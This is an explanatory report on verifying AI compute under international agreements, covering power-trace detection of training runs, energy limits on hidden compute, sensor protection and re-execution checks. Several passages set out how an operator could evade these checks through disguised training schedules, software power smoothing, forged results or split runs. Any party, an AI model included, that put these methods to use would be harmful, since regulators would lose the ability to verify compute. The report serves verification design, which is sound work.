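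The meters that data centres already have may be too slow. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. The meters in its rack power supplies average over one second, and the monitoring system records their readings only every few seconds. The meters also consistently overstate the power. The engineers checked them by connecting an oscilloscope to a rack's power input, but considered this too intrusive to do on every rack. A verifier would probably have to install a separate meter, which would be sensible anyway if the operator controls the existing ones.

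### Hiding a run by changing its schedule

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of altering a training run to hide its rhythm, assuming the operator knew exactly how the detector worked. Seven hid at most 24% of five-minute observations, and hiding that many made training take 2.6 times as long. The eighth was a class of changes to the training schedule, two versions of which hid 55% and 73% of observations without slowing down the chips.

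A training run that lasts for weeks gives the verifier many chances to detect it. To combine the evidence, Kimpson and colleagues compare each observation with 5,000 simulated observations of inference and calculate p, roughly the share that scored at least as high. They convert this to

e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiply the values of e together as the observations come in. The verifier raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. An observation with a p of 1% multiplies the total by 5, so five of these in a row would be enough. An observation with a p of 50% multiplies it by about 0.7. If the observations are independent, the chance of a false alarm stays below 0.1% however long the verifier keeps watching. In 2,000 simulated days of honest work, there were three false alarms, or 0.15%, which is close to that limit.

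Within six hours, this test caught every run that used the weaker version of the disguise. For the stronger version, it caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% after a day. Watching for longer would help little, because for nearly all the runs still undetected after a day, the evidence was not building up. The undetected runs also had similar cadences. The 87% is an average over randomly chosen cadences, so an operator who knew which ones were hard to detect might avoid detection considerably more often.

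The disguise makes the model learn less from the same amount of computation. Kimpson and colleagues measured this by training a language model with 30 million parameters. To reach the same quality as ordinary training, the weaker version of the disguise needed 267% more compute and the stronger version 93% more, or 81% after they adjusted the training settings. With 93% more compute, a run that would normally occupy 10,000 GPUs for three months would need almost six months or more than 19,000 GPUs. The extra compute could be quite different for the largest models, because the test model was tiny by current standards and a theoretical estimate for the weaker version varied from 53% to 184% depending on the properties of the run.

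Kimpson and colleagues did not test the tracker on combined disguises or on a small training run in a data centre that mainly serves models. When they reduced the main run's share of the power, they gave the rest to other training jobs, which have rhythms of their own. The detector could be improved, though. A version that considers all possible paths, not just the best one, raised detection of the stronger disguise from 28% to 36% of observations.

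### Slower cycles in real data centres

All these detection rates depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real data centre. Ko and Zhu found that their model of training produced power patterns similar to published ones, and researchers at Meta and Amazon's cloud division said it matched their experience. Ko and Zhu had no facility data for a more exact comparison. The size of the simulated power swings is probably not the main problem, since the simulated drop of 30% is much smaller than the 80% that Jensen and colleagues describe.

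A bigger concern is that the Viterbi tracker searches only for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it could miss the main rhythm of many large runs. Choukse and colleagues report that power swings can occur from more than once a second to once every tens of seconds, depending on job size. Jensen and colleagues analysed a trace based on Choukse and colleagues' recording and found that the largest dips were about 22 seconds apart. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) uses training steps of one to ten seconds.

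A verifier might still find a secondary rhythm, because a sharp, regular drop in power also creates weaker signals at multiples of its main frequency. Choukse and colleagues found that most of the fluctuation in their trace was between 0.2 and 3 Hz. The verifier could also search for slower cycles, but this would require longer frames. A 16-second frame contains 16 cycles of a one-second rhythm, while 16 cycles of a 22-second rhythm take almost six minutes, longer than the entire observation in the simulations. A long run leaves plenty of time for longer frames, but the rhythm would also have more time to drift within each one.

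Better public data would help settle these questions. Vercellino and colleagues note that the published trace from a large run covers only a few minutes and has no absolute scale. The recordings by Wang and colleagues are from individual GPUs and small groups, and do not capture the effects of the power equipment between the chips and a building meter. Realistic inference data matter just as much, because the verifier needs them to set the threshold. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) combines power patterns measured on servers into simulated traces for whole facilities. These traces could replace the random noise that Kimpson and colleagues used to represent inference.

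Kimpson and colleagues plan to use an external meter to record the power draw of many GPUs during training. A single GPU would be a poor substitute because it doesn't have to wait for other chips. On one A100, an older data-centre GPU, the training cycle changed the power draw by only about 0.4%.

### Regular loads that are not training

The tracker detects a regular rhythm, which isn't always a sign of training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other loads with similar rhythms, including a repetitive program unrelated to AI and inference requests that arrived in regular waves. They ran three classifiers more elaborate than the tracker on these loads, and each classifier flagged at least 97% of the traces from every load.

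Some ordinary inference might also cause false alarms, because jobs such as processing millions of documents in bulk, or running prefill on a separate group of servers, can repeat the same operations at regular intervals. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference does not create the facility-scale power patterns that training does. That is plausible for a chatbot whose users send requests at random times, but it may not be true of these more regular jobs.

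Hardware can produce a rhythm too. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues found a cycle at 0.31–0.45 Hz that came from the card's power management and appeared whenever the load varied. This should matter less in a large data centre, because the controllers on different cards are not synchronised. With 10,000 GPUs, the ratio of the controllers' signal to the training signal would be about 100 times smaller than on one GPU. A verifier could also keep a list of known rhythms at each site and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their instruments. But an operator who knew the list could make the training cycle match one of the ignored frequencies.

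If an agreement permitted small training runs, the tracker would detect their rhythms too. It can't measure a run's size, so the verifier would need a separate way to estimate how much computation took place.

Training is harder to detect when the chips are not tightly synchronized. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated a run with loosely coordinated steps, two of the three classifiers detected only about half the traces, although the third detected all of them. Fully asynchronous training, in which chips do not wait for each other, could leave no common cycle to detect. Asynchronous training can produce worse models, which is one reason most large runs are still synchronized. But Choukse and colleagues encourage developers to explore less synchronous methods because power swings strain the grid. The signal could therefore weaken even if nobody is trying to hide a training run.

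### Power smoothing

Grid operators dislike rapid, repeated changes in demand, which can damage generators and other equipment, especially if the swings match a frequency at which part of the grid naturally oscillates. Data centres can smooth their power use in several ways, and this smoothing can also hide training from a meter.

| Method | Reported effect | Would a meter closer to the chips help? |
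|---|---|---|
| Batteries and filters in or near the rack | Turned a sudden 80% drop into a change over tens of seconds | Yes, if it is between the battery and the chips |
| Minimum power level built into the GPU | Leaves swings of at least 20% of rated power | Not needed if the remaining swing is detectable |
| Software that gives GPUs extra work during pauses | Removed visible training swings across a large cluster | Probably not |

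Jensen and colleagues demonstrated the battery method on a 10-kilowatt prototype. The battery charges when the chips pause and discharges when they resume, so the power drawn from the grid changes only gradually. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate a battery large enough to flatten the whole load, but they suggest placing a meter between the battery and the chips, where the swings are still present. A meter on the battery itself would also work, because the battery must charge and discharge in time with the training. Either placement is simple if one large battery serves the building or a row of racks. If each rack has its own battery, the verifier needs a meter in every rack, which is much less convenient than measuring at the building.

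NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs can smooth their power draw, with adjustable limits on how quickly it rises or falls and how low it can go. Choukse and colleagues estimate that even at the highest smoothing setting, the remaining swings could be at least 20% of a GPU's rated power. For a 100-megawatt training job, that could mean swings of 20 megawatts, which a building meter might easily detect. The highest setting also increased energy use by 10.5% in their simulation.

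Software smoothing is a more serious problem for a verifier. The software gives each GPU meaningless calculations to do whenever training pauses, so the chip itself draws steady power, and a meter next to it would show the same flat line as a meter at the building. Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta's version eliminated the training pulses on a region-scale cluster and slowed applications by less than 3%. Oracle uses a similar method.

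Kimpson and colleagues conclude that hiding a training run is expensive, but their cost estimates do not cover smoothing as effective as Meta's. Their tracker still detected every run when they partly filled in the low-power phases. Meta's smoothed trace may also contain a faint rhythm, since its engineers only needed to make the power swings small enough for the grid. No one has published a test of the tracker on such a trace.

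A fast current probe on each GPU might distinguish the extra calculations from training, but it would require much more intrusive access. The agreement could also ban this software at sites that have promised to do only inference. If Uptime Institute is right that inference doesn't cause these swings, operators would have little legitimate need for the software at those sites. A site that declared only inference but drew unusually steady power would then be a good candidate for an inspection.

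## Can power draw show how much computation took place?

Several laws single out the most powerful AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and California's law sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Companies calculate these totals themselves. The EU accepts an estimate accurate to within 30%, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

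A rival government that wanted to check such figures independently could measure electricity use, since every operation uses energy. But this would give only a rough estimate, because the energy per operation varies a great deal and the operator controls most of what makes it vary. Kimpson and colleagues measured this variation on NVIDIA's A100 GPU in their paper on covert compute. They found that a power meter, even combined with a check on the declared number format, could miss hidden work equal to at least 41%, and perhaps as much as 116%, of what the chip could do at full speed in that format. Further checks might reduce this to about 6%, but one of them requires knowing the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can yet measure reliably.

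### Three ways to account for compute

In compute accounting, the verifier compares the work the chips could have done with the work the operator declared. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this, all of which assume that the verifier has separately confirmed that the declared work ran, for instance by re-execution.

The simplest is to count chip-hours. Meters on the servers' power supplies would show how long the chips were active, and the verifier would calculate how long the declared work should have taken:

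chip-hours needed = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation here means model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of a chip's theoretical peak that goes into operations the model strictly requires. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, give the formula

MFU = tokens per second × operations per token / peak operations per second

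Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 48 billion operations per token. If an H100 with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second processes 10,000 tokens a second, its model FLOP utilization (MFU) is 48%.

The difficulty is choosing the right utilisation. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in a study for the AI Act, puts the usual range for training language models at 20–60%. Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 1,000 hours, for a total of 10 million chip-hours, and the operator declares a training run of 1.44 × 10²⁵ operations. A verifier who assumes 50% utilisation will conclude that the run needed only 8 million chip-hours. An honest operator whose software reached only 40% would have needed all 10 million and couldn't account for the 2 million left over.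 An operator who did reach 50% could have spent those 2 million on a hidden run of 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the verifier would see the same total chip-hours in both cases.

Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilisation achievable in practice and helping honest operators to reach it, perhaps with compensation. This could work for ordinary training, where around 50% utilisation is already common. But an operator who secretly found a more efficient method would gain chip-hours the verifier didn't know about.

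Counting chip-hours can still show that a site stayed below a threshold, because no chip can exceed its peak speed. A site with 1,000 H100s could do at most 7.8 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations in 90 days. If a rule covered 16-bit training runs of 10²⁵ operations or more, the verifier could rule out a complete run at that site in that time without knowing the chips' utilisation.

A verifier could instead convert measured energy into a number of operations. This total covers everything the chips executed, which may be more than the model required. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. MFU leaves out this repeated work, while hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) includes it. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator truthfully declares a run of 10²⁵ operations although the chips executed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

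The extra half could equally be a hidden training run that the operator passes off as recomputation. Baker and colleagues propose limiting the ratio of HFU to MFU. A limit of 1 would remove this excuse, but it would also ban recomputation, which is a useful way to save memory, and make honest training less efficient. The conversion is easier for inference, which normally involves no recomputation.

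Even without recomputation, a given amount of energy may have several explanations. Baker and colleagues expect that a verifier might have a "menu of options" for each chip, such as one number of operations if it was training and another if it was serving a model. The operator would then have to show results that match one of the options. This choice could let an operator under-report its computation. Suppose one server could have done 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and another could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator could declare 100 units of each job when the servers really did 200 of each. The verifier could prevent this by requiring operators to assign jobs to servers efficiently, but it would then have to judge how they run their data centres.

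Kimpson's signature check uses the third approach, matching physical signatures. This approach avoids converting energy into operations, but it can't show whether the declared work needed all the chip-hours it used.

### Why the same power can mean different amounts of work

The standard formula for a chip's power, P = αCV²f + P_static, can be rewritten in terms of operations. If the chip completes N operations in each clock cycle, its rate of work is F = N × f. Replacing f with F/N gives

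P = rF + P₀, where r = αCV²/N

F is the number of operations per second and r is the energy each one uses. P₀ is the overhead, which includes idle power and, depending on where the meter is, power for cooling and other equipment. The clock frequency no longer appears, because a faster clock increases both the number of operations per second and the power draw. It still matters indirectly, since a chip usually needs a higher voltage to run faster.

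Engineers measure r in picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. At one picojoule per operation, a trillion operations a second use one watt. Kimpson and colleagues measured r on an A100 by running the same matrix multiplication in five number formats, with six kinds of input values and two arrangements of data in memory.

| What changes | Difference between cheapest and most expensive | Reason |
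|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 times | Longer numbers need more circuitry, and the chip completes fewer operations per cycle |
| Values of the numbers | 1.88 times | Circuits use energy when bits change between 0 and 1 |
| Location of the data | 1.04 times | Fetching data from more distant memory takes more energy |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 times (estimate) | Energy grows with the square of the voltage |

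Across all measurements, r ranged from 0.786 picojoules for 8-bit integers to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit numbers, a factor of about 25. The location of the data mattered little because matrix multiplication reuses each number many times after fetching it. Location would probably matter much more for decode, which spends most of its time moving data. The researchers could not control the clock on their machine, so the figure for voltage is an estimate that assumes the voltage can vary by about 10% in either direction.

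The effect of the values is the least intuitive, since the chip does the same number of operations whatever the values are. A possible explanation, from *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), is that each input bit to an arithmetic circuit may flip from one cycle to the next, and each flip uses energy. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a measurement by Bhalachandra and colleagues, in which an A100 drew 67% more power when it multiplied random values than when it multiplied fixed ones. The chip also ran about 4% slower with random values, so each operation used roughly 1.7 times as much energy. That is close to the factor of 1.88 that Kimpson and colleagues found, although the number formats differed.

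Even if a verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation could have taken anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. A chip that spent 200 watts on such work could have been doing between 91 trillion and 182 trillion operations per second. Under a rule with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the same meter reading could come from a run just below the threshold or from one almost twice as large.

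Power can look like a much better guide to computation when everyone cooperates. Enskat and Wiesner measured almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU and found that power rose roughly linearly with MFU. For most of the GPUs, a single line predicted power with an average error of about 10%. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size (how much text the chip processes at once) reduced the error to about 1%. For whole servers, *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports an error of 11.5% when predicting power from the number of operations, compared with 27–37% when using the manufacturer's maximum rating.

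These studies predict power from known work, but a verifier has to estimate work from measured power. On the A100, each percentage point of MFU added about 4.5 watts. An 11% error on a reading of 300 watts is 33 watts, or about seven percentage points of MFU. For a chip running at 28% MFU, the estimate of work would be off by roughly a quarter. The method also fails when the chip mostly waits for data. With the largest batches, the A100 did about 70 times as much useful work as with the smallest (28.1% MFU against 0.4%) but drew only 1.6 times the power (an average of 307 watts against 189).

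### How much hidden work could a meter miss?

Kimpson and colleagues use these uncertainties to calculate a limit on covert compute. They assume that the meter is accurate and that the declared work ran in its declared format. The verifier raises an alarm only if the chip used more energy than the declared work could have used at its most energy-intensive, with the highest plausible overhead. If the declared work used less than this maximum, the operator can use the difference for hidden work without causing an alarm.

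They express the hidden work in machines, where one machine is everything the chip could do at its published peak, in the declared format, over the whole period. Let h be the declared work in the same unit. The energy limit is then

[h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP₀ / F_max] / r_hidden

The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty about how much energy the declared work uses. The second is the uncertainty about the overhead, ΔP₀, divided by the chip's peak rate, F_max. Dividing by r_hidden, the least energy a hidden operation can use, converts the spare energy into a number of operations.

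Hidden work also has to fit on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the time, so the capacity limit is

(1 − h) × γ

where γ is how much faster the chip can run the hidden work's number format than the declared one. The most that an operator could hide is the smaller of the two limits.

For the A100, Kimpson and colleagues considered declared work in 16-bit numbers, which used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, and hidden work in 8-bit integers. They added increasing amounts of hidden work to a fixed ten-second period and measured how much the total energy rose, which gave a minimum of 0.51 picojoules per operation. This is lower than the lowest figure for declared work in 8-bit integers because it excludes the idle power that the chip would have drawn anyway.

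The overhead was uncertain by 41.2 watts. A cold, idle GPU drew 62.9 watts, while one that had just finished heavy work drew up to 96.2, and the researchers allowed for a further 5% error in the readings at each end. The chip's peak is 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and it can do 8-bit operations twice as fast, so γ is 2. The uncertainty in the overhead is therefore worth 41.2 / 312, or 0.132 picojoules per operation. The two limits are equal when the declared work takes up 42% of capacity:

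energy: [0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) + 0.132] / 0.51 ≈ 1.16

capacity: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

| Declared work, share of capacity | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Most that could be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 machines |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 machines |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 machines |
| 70% | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 machines |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 machines |

The result can exceed one machine because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as the 16-bit operations that define the unit. In the worst case, hidden work could fill all the time the declared work left free. Above 42%, the energy reading therefore adds nothing to what the verifier could already infer from the chip's capacity. The reading is more informative when the operator declares little work. For a GPU that is supposed to be idle, it would rule out hidden work above about a quarter of a machine, so it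 would be more useful for verifying a temporary shutdown than for monitoring a busy commercial service.

The figure of 1.16 is probably too pessimistic in some respects. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work can all use their minimum energy at once, which may not be possible on a real chip. When Kimpson and colleagues tried to hide work from the energy check on a real A100, they hid at most 0.41 machines' worth, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

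The hidden operations that used the least energy were also multiplications of zeros, which do no useful work. If the verifier could assume that the hidden work used 16-bit numbers, as much AI training does, the limit would fall from 1.16 to 0.66. That assumption may be less safe on newer chips. The Joint Research Centre notes that 8-bit floating-point training is showing promise, and that the shorter format typically doubles a chip's speed.

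Other simplifications could make the real limit higher. The energy readings came from the chip's own counter, but a meter outside the server would also measure power used for cooling and lost in conversion, which adds to the uncertainty about overhead. The clock speed hardly changed during the measurements of declared work, but a cheating operator could change it freely.

### What other checks would add

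Kimpson and colleagues then calculate how far the limit would fall if the verifier knew more. Each row in the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column multiplies the limit by the capacity of 10,000 A100s over 90 days, about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. This product is only a rough guide, because nobody has yet worked out the limit for a whole data centre, where the operator can also choose how to divide the work among chips.

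| What the verifier adds | Condition | Most that could be hidden, in machines | Same share of 10,000 A100s over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy reading and check of the number format | The declared work really ran | 1.16 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Re-execution of the declared work | Clock speed and data location are known, and the verifier's hardware has nearly the same energy cost | 0.34 | 8.2 × 10²⁴ |
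| Higher minimum cost for hidden work | Hidden work costs at least as much as two measured AI workloads | 0.071 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Narrower range for the overhead | The chip was in use throughout | 0.059 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

Re-execution helps because the verifier can measure how much energy the declared work uses with its actual numbers, instead of allowing for the full range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. Some uncertainty remains because the verifier's chips may use a different amount of energy than the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation. Measurements on three other A100s were within 2–3% of the first, which supports this assumption for chips of the same model. Kimpson and colleagues suggest a difference of 0.2 picojoules for chips from different manufacturers, which would raise the limit from 0.34 to 0.54.

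Repeating the operator's confidential work brings almost none of this benefit if the verifier doesn't know the operator's clock speed. Work that uses 2.19 picojoules per operation at a high voltage might use only 1.46 at a low one. A verifier who measured the higher figure would have to allow for the lower one, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.73 picojoules, compared with 1.09 before re-execution. With an uncertainty of 0.73, the formula gives a limit of about one machine.

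Kimpson and colleagues mention three ways to learn the clock speed, none of which is ready for use. The chip could report it through a channel that the operator can't falsify, the data centre could lock all its chips to one speed, or an antenna beside the rack could measure it from the chip's radio emissions. Once the verifier knew the clock speed, it could look up the voltage in the chip's table of voltages and frequencies.

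Nobody has tested the antenna for this purpose. Gan and colleagues accidentally picked up clock-speed changes from a laptop, which is somewhat encouraging because a verifier would want to detect those changes. But isolating one GPU's signal in a full data hall would be much harder.

The next reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that hidden work does something useful. Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, converted it to 8-bit integers and ran it on real text in two configurations. The configuration that used less energy needed at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much as multiplying zeros, so the same spare energy would allow only about a fifth as many operations. This is the weakest step for a rule about training, because both configurations run a finished model rather than train one. The researchers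 do not claim that all useful work takes this much energy.

The last step excludes the overhead of a cold GPU, since a chip that has been working throughout can't be cold. This narrows the uncertainty from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and brings the limit to 0.059. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the overhead. If a trusted on-site sensor could measure the overhead directly, the limit would fall to about 0.03.

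At a site of this size, these differences determine whether the verifier can rule out a hidden run above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. With only the meter and the format check, the verifier could not rule out a run nearly three times the threshold. Even the 0.41 machines from the practical test would perform about 10²⁵ operations. Re-execution at a known clock speed would reduce the amount of computation that could be hidden to just below the threshold, and the remaining checks would reduce it to well below.

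A percentage of hidden work that is acceptable at one site may be too high at a larger one. With 100,000 A100s, hidden work equal to just 5.9% of each chip's capacity would come to 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would be easier to enforce, and 10,000 A100s could not reach it in that time even if they did nothing but hidden 8-bit work. The calculation uses only the total energy from the power trace. Chips can't change their power or clock speed arbitrarily, so a verifier who modelled those constraints could probably rule out some of the possible hidden work.

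### Estimating the size of a training run

A threshold rule may also require the verifier to check the size of a run that the operator has admitted to. In 2026 one researcher tried to estimate this from GPU readings, first on a small computer and then on a pair of older data-centre GPUs. The basic estimator in both experiments was

operations = (energy above idle − energy for moving data − overhead power × time) / energy per operation

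The researcher fitted the estimator's energy-use values to training runs of known size, then tested the estimator on other runs. PyTorch provided the true number of operations.

| | NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano | Two NVIDIA V100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training set-ups | 21 | 88 |
| Number format | 32-bit | 16-bit |
| Error on honest work | 4.5% on average | 10.4% (median) with the best estimator |
| Error on disguised work | Not tested | About 25% (median) for the most effective disguise; at worst, an estimate 41% too low |

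The Jetson is a single-board computer for small experiments, with a power limit of 25 watts. The estimates for it had a low average error, but their accuracy varied. The researcher randomly split the set-ups into 14 for fitting and seven for testing, and repeated this 200 times. In 59% of the trials, at least one of the seven estimates was off by more than 10%.

On the V100s, the estimator's median error was 12.9% when it used power alone and rose to 15.1% when it also used memory activity and traffic between the two GPUs. This is encouraging for the use of a simple power meter, although all the readings came from the GPUs' own telemetry. A small neural network that used all three signals reduced the error to 10.4%, but it was the easiest estimator to fool.

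These errors are far smaller than the uncertainty Kimpson and colleagues found, mainly because the task was easier. Each experiment used a single number format, which removed the largest source of variation in energy per operation. The researcher also trained on random text and kept only set-ups in which the GPUs were busy at least 80% of the time. Most importantly, each run was the only work on the GPUs, so the estimator did not have to separate a declared job from a hidden one.

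An error of around 10% would be acceptable for checking an operator's own figure. It is well inside the EU's 30% margin and smaller than the difference between the two usual ways of calculating training compute, from hardware use and from the size of the model and its data. The Joint Research Centre found that these differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Centre also notes that thresholds currently distinguish between orders of magnitude, so modest errors matter only for runs close to a threshold.

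Underestimates that operators cause deliberately are more worrying. If an estimate can be 41% too low, a run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations could appear to be 10²⁵. A verifier could compensate by investigating any run that appeared to exceed 5.9 × 10²⁴, but would then question some operators who had stayed within the 10²⁵ limit. That margin might still be too small, because the same researcher both disguised the computation and estimated it, tested only a few disguises, and excluded any that more than doubled the GPU time.

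Dividing the work into pieces also caused the software that recognised when a run began and ended to count one run as four. An operator could easily use this method to evade a rule that applied to each run separately. The verifier could instead add up all the operations at a site over several months, but that total would include inference and small experiments, and the operator would have to show which operations belonged to which model.

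## How would sensors be installed, protected and checked against digital records?

A sensor reading helps a verifier only if there is a record of what the operator says the chips were doing. The operator has to finalize that record before learning which parts of it the verifier will check. The verifier also has to rerun some of the work, because no sensor can show whether an answer came from the declared model.

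No one appears to have tried the whole procedure on working hardware. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains the most detailed design for the digital records. Baker and colleagues explain how sensors could supplement such records.

### One job, from record to verdict

Suppose an operator declares that 256 of its 10,000 GPUs spent an hour serving one approved model. These GPUs receive users' requests and return answers over an external network link. A tap on the link copies the traffic, computes a cryptographic hash of each batch of packets, and sends only the hashes to the verifier.

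Both sides store the hashes. The operator also keeps the traffic and writes a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which requests. The manifest may be false, but the operator can no longer alter the traffic without causing a mismatch with the stored hashes.

Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must produce the matching traffic and the details needed to repeat the computation: the type of GPU, the exact model, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. All this goes into a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides help to secure. Each side's computers reassemble the request, check it against the hash, run the model again and compare the answers. They then check whether the agreement permits that model and that use.

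In Cankaya's design, the check can fail in three ways. If the traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, the operator fails outright. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the operator may have lied or there may have been a technical fault. If the two sides' computers produce different results, they release no result and an investigation begins.

Random checks are efficient. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

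1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsified 1% of the records. If the operator falsified only 0.1%, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many records the site has. But the sample contains only work that the operator recorded, so it would not reveal a model trained between requests.

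The verifier would therefore compare the same hour with other evidence. Telemetry should show the GPUs becoming busy when requests arrived. The sensor trace then allows three tests:

- **Timing:** activity should rise and fall when the records say it did.
- **Signature:** the trace should resemble recordings of the permitted work.
- **Energy:** the total should be within the range that the declared work could have used.

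The energy test needs a power meter, not just a clip-on current probe. Even after re-execution at a known clock speed, the test leaves a margin of about a third of an A100's capacity.

### What each channel would miss

The table shows how each kind of evidence would probably respond to six false declarations. It assumes that the sensors are genuine and that the operator can falsify telemetry.

| What really happened | Re-execution | Network tap | Telemetry | Physical sensor |
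|---|---|---|---|---|
| The declared job never ran and the chips were idle | Catches it unless the operator can forge the results | Shows missing traffic | Can be falsified | Catches it |
| A hidden job replaced the declared one | Catches it unless the operator can forge the results | May show unexplained traffic | Can be falsified | Catches it if the two jobs look different |
| A hidden job ran beside the declared one | Misses it | Catches it only if its data cross the link | Can be falsified | Catches it if the signature or energy changes enough |
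| The chips served a different model | Catches it | Supplies the traffic to check | Can be falsified | May miss it; untested |
| The approved model did something forbidden | Catches it if the verifier also screens the content | Supplies the content to screen | Misses it | Misses it |
| Extra chips ran on a separate network and power supply | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it unless it measures the whole building's heat |

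Forged results are a serious problem for re-execution. An operator might join records from separate training runs, or submit "training" code that just copies in parameters prepared earlier. Baker and colleagues describe defences with some experimental support, such as randomising a model's starting values and the order of its data. The verifier can also test whether the model remembers the data it supposedly saw most recently. These defences have had few tests and don't rule out new kinds of forgery.

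An operator could also do the declared work but exaggerate how much computing it took, leaving room for a hidden job. It might count the same job twice, submit code containing calculations that the chips never performed, or choose outputs that it could predict with little computation. The verifier could limit duplicate jobs and recompute intermediate results, but Baker and colleagues consider unperformed calculations the hardest of the three to detect.

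### When do two checks count as two?

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests using power, heat, sound and electromagnetic readings as extra checks on declarations. Each instrument would have its own way of proving that its data were genuine, so a cheating operator would have to defeat several devices at once. If an operator had a 20% chance of evading one check and an independent 5% chance of evading another, the chance of evading both would be 1%.

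Without independence, the calculation is

P(evade A and B) = P(evade A) × P(evade B, given that A has failed)

If a trick that beats A also beats B a quarter of the time, the chance of beating both is 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%, so using both is no better than using B alone.

Two instruments can provide independent checks against one kind of cheating but not another. A thermal sensor can help expose tampering with a power meter, but a workload disguised to draw the expected power will also produce roughly the expected heat. Logs and telemetry that both pass through the operator's software should count as one check. Re-execution and a current probe are a much better combination, because forging a result and imitating an electrical signal are different problems.

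Even this pair can fail together if the operator controls the schedule. Suppose the operator declares that a job processing millions of documents will take three hours, when it needs only two, and trains a model in the gaps. Re-execution confirms that the documents are real, telemetry shows busy GPUs, and a building meter records a rhythm that the document job seems to explain. The evidence is consistent because the verifier has compared all of it with the same misleading timetable. To test the timetable, the verifier could pick a random portion of the job, have the operator run it on GPUs the verifier chooses, and time it.

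Cankaya notes that a state could also build a copy of the monitoring system, test attacks on it in secret, and use only those that worked. The average evasion rate in published experiments may therefore understate how often real attacks would succeed. But the operator would still have to evade every layer on every attempt, and being caught once may be enough to lose the agreement's benefits.

How the verifier combines alarms matters as well. Take two independent checks that each detect 90% of hidden jobs and wrongly flag 1% of honest ones:

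| When the verifier investigates | Hidden jobs detected | Honest jobs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either check raises an alarm | 99% | 1.99% |
| Both checks raise an alarm | 81% | 0.01% |

The last figure would be much too low if a routine software update could set off both checks.

### Protecting the sensor

The operator will worry that a sensor could spy on or sabotage the data centre, and the verifier that the operator has altered the sensor. Baker and colleagues recommend that all parties use the same simple, open design, which both sides have examined and perhaps developed together. The operator would scan the devices before installation and take apart a random sample. The verifier would buy components from suppliers it trusts, put the sensors in enclosures that show whether they have been opened, and regularly inspect some of the sensors.

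Ansari argues that governance hardware should be tamper-evident, a lower standard than tamper-proof. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, takes a similar approach. Cankaya trusts seals less and wants cameras, sensors or guards to watch the equipment continuously, because nobody knows exactly what a rival state can do. Continuous watching seems sensible for a site with thousands of sensors, since an inspector might not examine a particular seal for months.

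Random tear-downs are good at detecting widespread tampering. If the operator has altered 100 of 10,000 sensors, opening 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered sensor. If it has altered only ten, the chance falls to about 26%. Sampling also saves little effort when there are few sensors. To have a 95% chance of finding a single altered meter among 310, inspectors would need to open 295.

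According to Harack and colleagues, inspectors might be needed intensively at first. After that, they might return at random, when the verifier demands a visit, or when the operator wants to change the hardware. Hardware changes could be frequent because AI chips often fail. Replacing a GPU may mean removing its probe, which gives the operator a legitimate reason to open a sealed enclosure. A verifier might need staff on site just to supervise repairs.

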